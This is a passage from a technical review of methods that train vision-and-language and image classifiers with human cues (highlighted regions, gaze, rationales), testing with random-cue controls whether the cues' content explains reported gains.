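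Random masking has a different weakness. It replaces only the sufficiency objective and leaves out the other three, so any generic effect of those three would look like an effect of the cues. A closer control would have kept all four objectives and either redrawn the marks in every pass or taken them from another image, but Ying and colleagues report neither. The comparison is still useful in practice, because anyone can use random masking without collecting cues. VisFIS beats random masking by 1.3 to 4.7 points.

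### Randomising one objective at a time

Ying and colleagues tested which objectives depend on the cues by giving random cues to one objective and real cues to the other three, using UpDn on CLEVR-XAI.

| Objective with random cues | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Change from full VisFIS | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full VisFIS) | 43.78 | | 72.82 |
| Sufficiency | 36.70 | −7.08 | 69.93 |
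| Alignment | 39.58 | −4.20 | 71.27 |
| Uncertainty | 41.87 | −1.91 | 72.51 |
| Invariance | 44.20 | +0.42 | 72.59 |

Giving the sufficiency objective random cues removes the entire gain, even though the other three objectives still have real cues. The drops from randomising each objective's cues separately can't be treated as shares of the gain, because they add up to 12.8 points, more than the 10.5 points VisFIS loses when all four objectives get random cues.

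The invariance objective loses nothing when its cues are random. This seems odd, because adding it alone to the baseline with real cues raised the score by 2.08 points. Perhaps reducing the model's sensitivity to almost any set of regions regularises it, whichever regions the cue marks. Or perhaps the other objectives already teach the model what this one would. Ying and colleagues don't report training the invariance objective alone on random cues, which would help to separate these explanations. The result shows that a method can beat its random control as a whole while one of its parts makes no use of the cues.

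### Why fixed masks hurt and changing masks help

The random cues in this test were fixed, so the sufficiency objective hid the same regions of an image in every pass. Random masking uses the same loss but hides different regions each time, and it raised the score on CLEVR-XAI by 2.28 points. The fixed masks lowered VisFIS's score by 7.08 points.

Suppose a mask hides each region with probability one half. If the masks are fixed, the relevant object stays hidden in half of the masked images through all 50 passes. The model can fit those images only by guessing from the question or memorising them, and neither helps with new questions. If the masks change between passes, each object is visible in about 25 of the 50. The model can then learn to use the object when it is visible, and the missing regions add mild noise that discourages it from relying too much on any one region. This account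 fits the results, though nobody has tested it directly.

HINT and SCR scored the same with fixed and variable random cues. But for a method that hides parts of the input, the choice between fixed and variable cues can determine whether the random control improves or hurts performance.

Changing masks also provide the best-matched comparison in the study. When the sufficiency objective is the only addition to the baseline, the model scores 40.91 with human cues and 39.08 with changing random masks. Human cues give a gain of 4.11 points over the baseline. Random masks give 2.28 of those points without any cues, and the other 1.83 come from knowing which regions to hide. The match may still be imperfect if the two versions hide different amounts of the image.

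### How stable is the gain?

The gain of 6.98 points comes from one split of CLEVR-XAI into training and test questions. When Ying and colleagues split the dataset at random three more times, VisFIS gained 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points, so a typical gain may be half the published one or less. Baseline accuracy on the new splits was between 50.40 and 58.75, far above the original 36.80, so the original out-of-distribution test was unusually hard. Ying and colleagues don't report results for random cues or random masking on the new splits, so the size of the content effect there is unknown.

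The amount of training data matters too. On GQA, the out-of-distribution gain was clearest with 10,000 to 300,000 training questions. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* trained VisFIS on 580,000 questions and found a gain of only 0.9 points with ordinary inputs, but a larger gain after correcting the inputs and cues.

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) independently reran the comparison in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, training UpDn five times with each method on the same GQA sample but with image features from another object detector. The median out-of-distribution score was 30.83 for the baseline, 31.34 for HINT and 33.42 for VisFIS. VisFIS's gain of 2.6 points is close to the original 3.1, so the original gain is unlikely to be an accident of the training runs or the detector. The rerun did not include random cues, so it confirms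 the total gain but does not show what caused it.

They also measured grounding without using gradients. A question counts as well grounded if the model keeps its answer when it sees only the relevant regions and changes it when it sees only the irrelevant ones. On the out-of-distribution test, the share of well-grounded questions was 19.33% for the baseline, 19.59% for HINT and 25.18% for VisFIS. VisFIS improved much more than HINT, but this measure closely resembles its sufficiency and uncertainty objectives, so VisFIS was in effect trained for it.

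### When does agreement with people predict a correct answer?

Selvaraju and colleagues attributed HINT's gains to better agreement between the model's sensitivities and human judgement. VisFIS does not fit that explanation well. On CLEVR-XAI, its average agreement with the human scores is 22.67 (a rank correlation times 100), lower than the baseline's 28.82. Across all the UpDn models that Ying and colleagues trained on this dataset, average agreement correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19, an interval that includes zero).

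A list of important regions is only an explanation of the model, and it can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Agreement with human cues measures only plausibility. A program that learns to write explanations from human examples may produce very plausible ones that have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such an explanation could mislead a judge who sees it alongside a prediction about reoffending.

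One can test faithfulness by hiding regions. Let $p$ be the model's probability for its chosen answer with the whole image. If the explanation names the right regions, keeping only those regions should leave $p$ almost unchanged, and hiding them should lower it:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p_{all} - p_{kept}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p_{all} - p_{hidden}$$

Here the regions to keep or hide come from the model's own ranking, whereas the sufficiency objective uses the human marks. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.80. If it gives 0.79 when it sees only its top-ranked regions and 0.30 without them, the sufficiency score is 0.01 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.50. Ying and colleagues averaged each score over the top 10%, 25% and 50% of regions, and put both scores in their best category.

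They then compared plausibility with accuracy at different levels of faithfulness, using 4 million test predictions by UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rises from about 12.5% where the explanation agrees least with people to about 90% where it agrees most. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement is almost unrelated to accuracy. The pattern also appears on GQA, on VQA-HAT and with LXMERT, though it is sometimes weaker.

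Ying and colleagues suggest that VisFIS works by making faithful explanations more plausible, but they note that the pattern need not be causal. Easy questions could produce it without any effect of training. If a question concerns one large, obvious object, the model is more likely both to answer correctly and to rank that object first, as people do. The published analysis doesn't separate models trained with random cues from the others, so it doesn't show whether random cues remove the pattern.

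The distinction also weakens some earlier evidence on grounding. The rank correlations for HINT and SCR used gradient-based sensitivities, and Ying and colleagues found that gradient-based explanations can be rather unfaithful. On GQA, hiding the regions with the highest sensitivities for the predicted answer lowered the model's confidence by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for hiding the regions with the most attention. But the plain gradient was the best choice for training VisFIS, so a method that explains a model poorly can still be useful for training it.

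### Do "right reason" measures predict performance on new data?

If VisFIS teaches models to be right for the right reasons, measures of those reasons should improve. Ying and colleagues used three measures that mirror the training objectives: accuracy with only the important regions visible, how often the answer stays the same when unimportant regions appear, and the model's confidence when it sees only unimportant regions, where lower is better.

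| Training, UpDn on CLEVR-XAI | Accuracy from important regions | Stability of the answer | Confidence from unimportant regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.82 | 77.89 | 55.17 |
| Random masking without cues | 73.59 | 92.59 | 60.93 |
| VisFIS, real cues | 76.65 | 91.72 | 43.64 |

VisFIS improves all three measures, but random masking produces 89% of that improvement in the first column and slightly more improvement than VisFIS in the second. Models trained with hidden regions handle hidden regions better, whether or not the training indicates which regions matter. Only the improvement in the third measure clearly depends on the cues.

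Ying and colleagues then tested whether the three measures help predict a model's accuracy when the priors change. Across their UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI, in-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy, while the measures individually had correlations of 0.333, 0.157 and 0.021. Combining all three with in-distribution accuracy gave 0.852, no better than in-distribution accuracy alone. The measures also added nothing on VQA-HAT or with LXMERT, and on GQA they raised the correlation only from 0.859 to 0.875.

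This might mean that the measures fail to capture grounding, or that out-of-distribution accuracy does not depend on it very much. There is evidence that the second explanation is at least partly right. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined GQA-CP-large, a bigger split that Ying and colleagues built in the same way. UpDn answered 44.60% of the split's out-of-distribution questions correctly. It answered 29.66% correctly without being well grounded, as measured by the keep-and-hide test that Reich and colleagues used in 2023, so two thirds of its correct answers did not need good grounding.

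Grounding still made some difference. On the smaller GQA sample, Reich and colleagues found that UpDn correctly answered about 57% of the well-grounded questions and 53% of the others when the priors stayed the same, and about 44% and 30% when the priors changed.

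## Can poor cues or missing image content hide a real benefit?

The comparisons so far treat the real cues as correct. Reich and Schultz dispute this in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. A cue score depends on where a region lies in the picture, but the model receives only the detector's description of each region, which may be wrong. Suppose a question asks which animal is in a field, and the detector has mistaken the cow for a horse. The cue marks the right spot, but a method that follows it trains the model to answer "cow" from the features of a horse. If many cues are like this, a tie with random cues may only mean that bad cues are no better than random ones.

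### How often is the content missing?

Reich and Schultz checked how often the detected regions in GQA-CP-large contained everything a question needed. GQA suits this check because its questions come from templates, and most of them point to annotated objects with names and attributes. The regions were sufficient for only 30% of the training questions, 27% of the in-distribution test questions and 26% of the out-of-distribution test questions.

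The usual way of making cues adds to the problem. Location matching scores a region by how far its box overlaps a relevant object, regardless of what the detector identified there. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, it marked an average of 5.4 regions per training question as relevant. Content matching, which also requires the right name and attributes, marked 2.6. Reich and Schultz conclude that more than half of the location-matched regions are irrelevant. That slightly overstates the problem, because a region with the right object and one wrong attribute also fails the content match.

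The results of Shrestha and colleagues leave room for a content effect of about half a point in HINT's overall score. Suppose that only 30% of their cues were usable, as in GQA, and that the rest had no effect. Accurate cues for every question would then have raised the score by at most 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7 points. This estimate is crude, since harm from wrong cues may cancel some of the benefit. But even if better cues would have added something, the original explanation of HINT's 8-point gain still fails, because random cues produced that gain too.

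### Repairing the inputs and the cues

Nobody can read or edit an ordinary region vector by hand, so Reich and Schultz built symbolic features, which describe each region with a word vector for the object's name, another for its attributes, and four coordinates. This let them check and correct the model's input.

The corrections, called infusion, applied only to the training data and only to objects relevant to the question. If a region overlapped a relevant object but had the wrong name or attributes, infusion replaced them with the right ones. If no region overlapped the object enough, it added a new region from the annotations. At test time, every model received the detector's uncorrected output.

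Location matching and content matching produce two sets of cues. Location matching scores a region by its largest overlap with any relevant object. Content matching gives a region the maximum score if the overlap exceeds 0.5 and the name and attributes are right, and the minimum score otherwise.

Finally, they selected the test questions for which the detector had found all the relevant content, about 42,000 of the 161,000 out-of-distribution questions. On the rest, even a perfectly grounded model may lack the information it needs. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on the answerable questions. In the table, attention alignment is an added loss that raises the cosine similarity between the model's attention weights and the cue scores.

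| Method | Ordinary features, location cues | Repaired features, location cues | Repaired features, content cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no cues) | 55.92 | 62.54 | 62.54 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 66.40 | 68.84 |
| Attention alignment | 55.25 | 63.99 | 66.17 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 63.43 | 64.17 |
| SCR | 56.13 | 63.92 | 64.34 |

### Better features or better cues?

The best score, 68.84, is 12.92 points above the ordinary baseline. Repairing the features, without any cue method, accounts for 6.62 of those points, just over half. VisFIS with location cues adds 3.86 points, and switching to content cues adds another 2.44.

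Each method should therefore be compared with the baseline that uses the same features. On ordinary features, VisFIS gains 1.68 points and SCR 0.21, while HINT and attention alignment lose about a point or less. On repaired features with content cues, all four methods gain: 6.30 points for VisFIS, 3.63 for attention alignment, 1.80 for SCR and 1.63 for HINT. The gain for attention alignment contrasts with the earlier finding by Selvaraju and colleagues that it was useless on VQA-CP, although they used a ranking loss rather than cosine similarity.

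VisFIS with content cues also gains 2.59 points on answerable in-distribution questions, so its benefit isn't confined to changed priors. On the full in-distribution test, however, it scores 61.33, slightly below the ordinary baseline's 62.12. Training on corrected inputs seems to lower the score slightly when the test inputs still contain the detector's errors.

The repaired baseline also contains some cue information, because infusion corrects only the objects that matter for the question, so the relevance annotations reach the model through its input. Reich and Schultz trained on a third kind of feature, built from every annotated object regardless of the question. Without any cue method, these features gave 63.78 on the answerable out-of-distribution questions, so accurate inputs can produce the improvement without singling out the relevant objects.

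The results with that third kind of feature also show that the cue methods need more than accurate inputs. VisFIS scored 63.15 and attention alignment 62.52, both below the baseline, while HINT and SCR gained less than a point. This may be because the training inputs had become too different from the test inputs. The baseline's accuracy on the full in-distribution test fell to 55.46 with these features.

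### Do the gains rise with cue quality?

Switching from location cues to content cues is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the study, because the model, method, features and test questions stay the same. Most of the generic effect of the added penalty should therefore cancel out. The score rises by 2.44 points for VisFIS, 2.18 for attention alignment, 0.74 for HINT and 0.42 for SCR.

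The two smaller rises may be due to chance. Reich and Schultz don't report how much their GQA results vary between training runs, but in their next paper they trained UpDn five times on the same split, and single runs differed from the average out-of-distribution score by up to 0.66 points. HINT and SCR may also have had little opportunity to benefit, because the study used the very small loss weights that Ying and colleagues had chosen for them.

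The results for LXMERT are less uniform. Reich and Schultz pretrained a small version on GQA-CP-large alone. With repaired features, it scored 69.90 without a cue method, 68.47 with VisFIS and location cues, and 72.73 with VisFIS and content cues, so whether VisFIS helped or hurt depended on the quality of the cues. SCR scored 70.00 with both sets of cues. HINT scored 67.53 with location cues and 67.66 with content cues, so its drop from the baseline had little to do with where the cues pointed.

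Besides changing accuracy, content matching marks about half as many regions and replaces graded scores with all-or-nothing ones. VisFIS hides the regions that a cue leaves unmarked, so content cues probably also hide more of the picture, and attention alignment gets a more concentrated target. To separate these effects, one could test whether keeping a random half of the location-matched regions helps as much as keeping the correct half.

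*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* includes no model trained with random or shuffled cues on repaired features, so it is unclear why VisFIS gains 3.86 points with location cues. Some of the gain could be a generic effect of hiding regions, which might help more when the regions left visible are reliable. Ying and colleagues found no such benefit from random masking on ordinary GQA features, but that may not hold for repaired ones. The gains of HINT and SCR are even harder to interpret because they are small and have no random control.

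Other evidence suggests that clean cues alone would not have been enough for HINT to beat random masking. Ying and colleagues describe CLEVR-XAI, which has exact outlines of relevant objects, as a low-noise setting. VisFIS had its largest advantage over random masking on this dataset, which fits the objection that poor cues can hide a benefit. But HINT still gained less than random masking did on the same dataset.

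### Measuring grounding by removing regions

Better cues should also improve grounding, and Reich and Schultz measured this with FPVG (Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding), the keep-and-hide test that Reich and colleagues introduced in 2023. If $\hat{a}_{all}$, $\hat{a}_{rel}$ and $\hat{a}_{irrel}$ are the model's answers with all regions, only the relevant ones and only the irrelevant ones, the question counts as well grounded when

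$$\hat{a}_{all} = \hat{a}_{rel} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{a}_{all} \neq \hat{a}_{irrel}$$

Suppose the question is about the colour of a cube. A model passes if it answers "red" with the whole image, "red" with only the cube and "blue" without the cube. It fails if it answers "red" all three times, because it didn't need the cube. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a model can be well grounded and still give the wrong answer.

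The condition on irrelevant regions greatly lowers the share of questions that count as well-grounded. When Reich and colleagues dropped it, UpDn's share on the smaller GQA sample rose from 19.33% to 76.33% out of distribution. A model that ignores the image would score 100% on this weaker test.

To check that FPVG reflects what the model uses, they also ranked the regions by hiding each one in turn and recording how much the model's score fell. In well-grounded questions, 29.8% of the relevant regions were near the top of this ranking, compared with 16.0% in the other questions. A gradient-based ranking of the kind HINT trains on barely separated the two groups, at 10.4% and 8.5%.

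FPVG depends on correct annotations. In an example from Reich and colleagues, a question asks about a footballer's shirt, and the annotation marks only one player although his teammates wear the same shirt. Removing that player leaves the answer visible, so a well-grounded model may fail the test. FPVG also needs a rule for deciding which regions are relevant, which can match them by location or by content. The next table gives the percentage of well-grounded questions under both rules, for UpDn on the answerable out-of-distribution questions.

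| Training | FPVG, location matching | FPVG, content matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features, no method | 25.32 | 12.92 |
| Repaired features, no method | 31.03 | 17.35 |
| Repaired features, VisFIS, location cues | 33.55 | 18.14 |
| Repaired features, VisFIS, content cues | 36.66 | 22.32 |
| Repaired features, attention alignment, location cues | 31.86 | 17.35 |
| Repaired features, attention alignment, content cues | 35.21 | 21.10 |

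The percentages roughly halve when relevance depends on content, so the absolute figures mean little and the order of the models is more informative. Content cues beat location cues whether FPVG defines relevance by content or by location, even though location matching should favor location cues. Accurate cues therefore seem to improve grounding, at least for these two methods.

### VQA-HAT: better grounding, same accuracy

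The repair worked much less well on VQA-HAT. Reich and Schultz had to take object names from annotations that cover only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and include no attributes. The human attention maps don't name objects, so the researchers had to infer the relevant ones from the sharpened areas. They trained each model five times and again tested on answerable questions.

With repaired features, VisFIS and attention alignment each roughly doubled UpDn's share of well-grounded questions, but out-of-distribution accuracy stayed flat with VisFIS and fell with attention alignment. The well-grounded share, measured by content matching, rose from 8.37% to 18.73% with VisFIS and to 15.25% with attention alignment. Accuracy was 28.56 without any of the methods, 28.62 with VisFIS, 28.90 with HINT, 28.34 with SCR and 26.63 with attention alignment.

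The test could easily have missed a modest gain because it has only about 1,600 questions and individual runs differed from their average by around 2 points. Reich and Schultz also point out that VQA-HAT questions often need common sense and refer less directly to objects, and they recommend GQA for this kind of analysis. GQA is a sensible choice for studying the mechanism, but HINT and SCR became known for their results on VQA questions, where there is still no clear sign that better cues raise accuracy.

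### Can a model pass an out-of-distribution test without grounding?

Accuracy can stay flat while grounding improves if the test doesn't require grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz argue that this is true of the usual out-of-distribution tests. They start from a simple condition for an ideal test:

$$\text{correct answer} \rightarrow \text{correct reasoning} \land \text{good grounding}$$

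A model should be able to answer correctly only if it uses the relevant part of the image and reasons correctly about it. It follows that no answer should be both correct and badly grounded, and that accuracy should never exceed the share of well-grounded questions. Both are easy to check with FPVG. Even on an ideal test, better grounding may not raise accuracy, because the model may still reason badly.

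Four common tests fail these checks by a wide margin. The results are averages over five runs of UpDn. Kervadec and colleagues built the GQA-OOD benchmark from rare answers.

| Out-of-distribution test | Accuracy | Correct and well grounded | Correct but badly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large | 44.60 | 14.94 | 29.66 |
| GQA-OOD | 43.72 | 15.82 | 27.90 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 41.53 | 14.16 | 36.15 |
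| VQA-HAT-CP | 40.80 | 11.83 | 33.94 |

In the two VQA rows, the last two columns add up to more than the accuracy because FPVG counts an answer as correct if at least one annotator gave it. Between 64% and 74% of the correct answers are badly grounded. Reich and Schultz call these shortcuts, ways to get the right answer that bypass the intended solution. Changing the priors between training and test removes some shortcuts but evidently leaves many.

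FPVG probably overstates bad grounding on yes/no questions. When the relevant object is removed, a grounded model still has to answer "yes" or "no", and it will often repeat its first answer by chance. It then fails the test even though it used the object. Even on open questions alone, however, 54% of UpDn's correct answers on GQA-CP-large and 61% on VQA-CP v2 were badly grounded.

Reich and Schultz then built GQA-AUG, a test that is harder to pass this way. They took about 16,000 questions whose answers name an object and edited the symbolic features of the relevant regions, changing a cat to a dog or a bird, for example, while keeping the question the same. This gave 156,000 new test cases. A model that guesses "cat" from the wording gets most of them wrong.

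UpDn scored 40.09 on the original questions and 16.27 on the edited ones, and it gave correct but badly grounded answers to only 3.70% of the edited questions. After training on infused features, UpDn scored 64.36 on the edited questions, and three other models rose from 14–21 to 59–64. UpDn had no cue loss in these runs, so training with reliable content in the relevant regions was enough for it to learn to use those regions. The paper didn't test HINT, SCR or VisFIS on GQA-AUG, so it doesn't show whether cues add any benefit there.

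Accuracy can hide differences in grounding in recent models too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared two versions of a model that answers questions about medical images, each trained with different reinforcement learning. Both scored 63% on the VQA-RAD benchmark. One scored 51% when the images were blank, and the other gave the same answer to 71% of the questions after the researchers shuffled the images. Video benchmarks have a similar weakness. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered between 58% and 63% of the questions on three video benchmarks without any visual input.

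Other evidence suggests that grounding and robustness can go together. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how well models stay grounded over long tasks. This measure had a correlation of 0.83 with out-of-distribution robustness (p = 0.003), but these figures imply a sample of only about ten models. Long tasks may demand more grounding than single questions because a grounding mistake in one step carries into later steps.

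## Do human gaze and highlighted words pass the same test?

Researchers have also trained classifiers on eye movements and on words that people highlighted as reasons for an answer. The content of the cues clearly mattered in one set of experiments, where the training images contained a planted shortcut and the cues marked its position. There is less evidence that content matters for eye movements. Studies of highlighted words mostly compare the trained model with a baseline without highlights, so the cause of any gain is unclear.

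### Marking a planted shortcut

In explanatory interactive learning, a person marks what is wrong with an explanation of a model's answer, and further training uses the marks as cues. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compared six such methods, giving each both correct and arbitrary marks.

The images are handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Each training image has a 4 × 4 grey square in one corner, and the square's shade reveals the right answer. In the test images the shade is random. A model trained without cues learns to use the square and scores 78.9 on the digits, compared with 98.8 on a version of the data without squares. The corresponding scores on clothing are 58.3 and 89.1.

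Five of the methods are penalty-style and need marks on the part the model should ignore, so their correct marks cover the square. The sixth is a version of HINT that rewards the model for using the marked part, so its correct marks cover the digit or the garment. The arbitrary marks cover a 5 × 3 rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge. On the digits, this rectangle touches neither the square nor the digit, so unlike a random cue, it can't be right by chance. It has 15 pixels and the square has 16, so the correct and arbitrary marks are almost the same size for the five penalty-style methods.

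RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalises the squared gradients inside the marked area, while RRR-G, RBR and CDEP penalise other measures of the marked area's influence. CE ("counterexamples") adds copies of the training images with the marked pixels randomised, and has no penalty. The table gives changes in test accuracy, in points, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Digits, total gain | Digits, generic effect | Digits, content effect | Clothing, total gain | Clothing, generic effect | Clothing, content effect |
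|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 19.9 | 3.3 | 16.6 | 31.1 | 1.4 | 29.7 |
| RRR-G | 18.5 | −4.2 | 22.7 | 20.3 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| RBR | 20.2 | −22.1 | 42.3 | 29.3 | −37.3 | 66.6 |
| CDEP | 18.2 | 17.8 | 0.4 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| HINT | 17.7 | 4.1 | 13.6 | −0.1 | −3.2 | 3.1 |
| CE | 20.0 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 29.4 | −1.2 | 30.6 |

RRR and CE pass easily, since almost all of their gain disappears when the marks point elsewhere. CDEP fails on the digits, where arbitrary marks produce 98% of its gain. On clothing, they produce two thirds. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* concludes that CDEP does not pass this sanity check. RBR's content effects are huge mostly because arbitrary marks hurt performance, as training on them seems to have collapsed.

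HINT does better here than it did on VQA-CP, at least on the digits, where about three quarters of its gain depends on the content of the marks. This version of HINT uses a different loss, the squared difference between the model's importance map and the mask, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. On clothing, complete masks gave no gain, but masks covering only the top half of each garment gave a 21-point gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better cues help more.

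Much of the contrast with visual question answering is probably due to the kind of shortcut involved. A grey square occupies one part of the image, so a cue can mark that part for the model to ignore. The priors in VQA-CP come from the wording of the question, so marking the image cannot stop the model from using them. However, CDEP shows that a penalty can weaken even a localised shortcut without information about its location.

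The arbitrary marks lie on a part of the image that is nearly always blank, which weakens them as a control because a penalty for using that part may require little change in the model. Marks placed on the digit itself, or taken from another image whose square is in a different corner, would be a harder test.

The same methods brought no gain on real medical images. The researchers trained a network to tell benign from malignant skin lesions in photographs, some of which had coloured patches next to the lesion. They then tested it on images without patches. The network scored 88.4 without cues, and no method beat that. Several methods did make the network depend less on the patches. With RRR-G, the share of the patch area highlighted by one importance measure fell from 35.2% to 0.9%. However, RRR-G trains on that measure, and the share fell less on two others, from 33.2% to 11.9% and from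 63.6% to 34.7%.

### Blurring what people did not look at

Researchers can use eye movements in training by editing the images. Van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022), in *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, recorded where 48 people looked while they sorted photographs into twelve categories, such as dogs, trains and flowers. They then fine-tuned a network called AlexNet on 30 photographs per category. One version of the training set kept the parts people had looked at and blurred the rest. A contrasting version did the reverse, which makes it an irrelevant cue.

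They trained each kind of network 23 times and tested it on other photographs. They also correlated each network's importance map with a map of human gaze.

| Training images | Share of the image blurred | Accuracy | Median similarity to human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 88.27 | 0.24 |
| Blurred where people did not look | 76% | 82.22 | 0.23 |
| Blurred where people looked | 24% | 81.11 | 0.10 |

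Human gaze brought no gain here. Blurring lowered accuracy by about 6 points even when it spared the parts people looked at, and it did not make the network's importance maps more similar to human gaze. The inverse blur, which was the control, lowered that similarity by more than half. So the two blurred conditions differ in similarity because the control did harm, much as with the grounding scores for HINT and SCR.

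The 1.11-point difference in accuracy is harder to interpret. Van Dyck and colleagues call it significant in their results (p = 0.038) but not in their discussion. Their test statistic gives that p-value before any correction for multiple comparisons. Correcting for the six possible comparisons among people and the three kinds of network would raise it to about 0.23.

The human version also blurs three times as much of each picture, yet the network trained on it scored at least as well. This suggests that the parts people look at carry more useful information per pixel. A random blur covering 76% of the image would test this directly, but the experiment didn't include one. The shuffled gaze maps that Knights used are closer to the right control.

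### Looking at the right place, or just at fewer places

Human maps mark only a small part of the picture, so a network that learns from them may benefit simply from focusing more narrowly, whatever it focuses on. In *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023) tested this on the task Boyd and colleagues had used, telling real faces from computer-generated ones.

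They divided the network's importance map into a grid of 7 × 7 cells and measured its spread by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i} s_i \log s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the total importance in cell $i$. An even spread over all 49 cells gives 3.89. Ordinary training gave about 3.65, equivalent to an even spread over 38 cells. Training on human maps lowered this to 3.30, or 27 cells, and the human maps themselves averaged 3.0, or about 20 cells.

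Piland and colleagues then replaced the human maps with penalties on the entropy alone. These penalties push the network to concentrate on fewer cells without favoring particular ones. The scores are averages over ten runs on the measure Boyd and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Added to the ordinary loss | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.561 | |
| Match the human maps | 0.636 | 0.075 |
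| Match only the average entropy of the human maps | 0.710 | 0.149 |
| Minimise the logarithm of the entropy | 0.731 | 0.170 |
| Minimise the entropy | 0.758 | 0.197 |
| Match the human maps and minimise the logarithm of the entropy | 0.775 | 0.214 |

Matching a single number taken from the human maps produced twice the gain of matching the maps themselves. Two of the penalties used no human data and produced even larger gains. A narrower focus is therefore enough to produce a larger gain than human maps do.

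The content of the maps may still have value. Adding them to the logarithmic penalty raised the score from 0.731 to 0.775. (The paper's conclusion gives this difference as 0.024, which doesn't match its own averages.) But the combined method scored only 0.017 higher than plain entropy minimisation, a gap that could be chance given standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03 over ten runs. Combining the penalty with maps from other faces would show whether the human maps contribute anything specific to each picture. There is reason to doubt that they do, because Boyd and colleagues found that a blob in the centre of these aligned faces worked better than human maps.

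The centre of the image is also a strong control for gaze. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, trained networks without labels on about 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Each network received squares cropped around the wearer's point of gaze and learned to represent squares from nearby moments similarly. Measured gaze was available for only 45 hours, so a model predicted the rest. For comparison, the researchers cropped squares around the centre of the frame or the spot selected by a classical model of visual salience.

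They then tested how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from what a network had learned. With a ResNet50 network, gaze squares scored 46.94 on broad categories and centre squares 46.58. On fine distinctions, such as models of car, the scores were 38.42 and 37.77. Gaze squares had a larger lead, 67.00 to 62.83, in recognising the same individual object from new angles or against new backgrounds. Squares chosen by the salience model scored 65.92 on that task, which closes about three quarters of the gap, although the paper's text says they close only a small fraction of it. On the other two tasks, the salience squares did worse than centre squares.

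Predicted gaze thus helps a little more than centring, and the gain is clear for one task. This test differs slightly from those in the other studies, because gaze determines the network's input and no loss compares the network's attention with a human map.

### Training attention on highlighted words

For text, the usual cue is a rationale, a set of words that a person highlighted as the reason for a label. Many current classifiers compute an attention weight for each word, and attention regularisation adds a penalty when these weights differ from the highlights:

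$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\, L_{attention}(a, \hat{a})$$

Here $a$ marks the highlighted words, $\hat{a}$ lists the attention weights, usually from the last layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $L_{attention}$ is often the average absolute difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$, with $a$ scaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a person highlights "truly" and "lovely" in the five-word review "a truly lovely little film". The target is 0.5 for each of these words and 0 for the others. If the model spreads its attention evenly, with 0.2 on each word, the differences are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the penalty is their mean, 0.24. Highlighting "a" and "film" instead would give the same penalty. A random-word control is therefore easy to build, and its starting penalty closely matches the one for the human highlights.

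In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined how such training affects performance on new kinds of text. They trained a language model to tell positive from negative film reviews using short snippets, then tested it on other review collections, with three runs per method. On new snippets of the same kind, no version was significantly better than the baseline's 94.22. One attention-trained version raised accuracy from 89.83 to 96.17 on long film reviews and from 92.07 to 94.75 on restaurant reviews. In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a version that compared the highlights with gradients raised the score on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.15 to 55.26.

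As a partial control, Joshi and colleagues also replaced the human highlights for each snippet with every word that appears in general lists of emotionally loaded words. With one gradient-based version, this gave 92.02 on product reviews, 94.10 on restaurant reviews and 95.83 on long film reviews, compared with 92.02, 94.55 and 95.50 for human highlights. The lists gave nearly the same gain without anyone having to read the individual snippets. But emotional words, like the nouns that worked for SCR, are still a sensible cue, and neither comparison includes a model trained on randomly chosen words.

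### Do the models use the highlighted words?

A study without a random control can still test whether the gain comes with greater reliance on the highlighted words. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) tests this with the same type of language model and 15 runs per condition. It measures each word's importance in several ways, including some that training did not target, and scores how well each ranking separates highlighted words from the rest. A score of 50 is chance level.

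The table shows this agreement for last-layer attention and for DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through all the layers. The last two columns give scores on new kinds of review.

| Training | Agreement, last-layer attention | Agreement, DecompX | Long film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 35.6 | 57.5 | 91.01 | 94.41 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.10 | 95.09 |
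| Last-layer attention forced to match | 87.6 | 56.8 | 90.59 | 94.52 |
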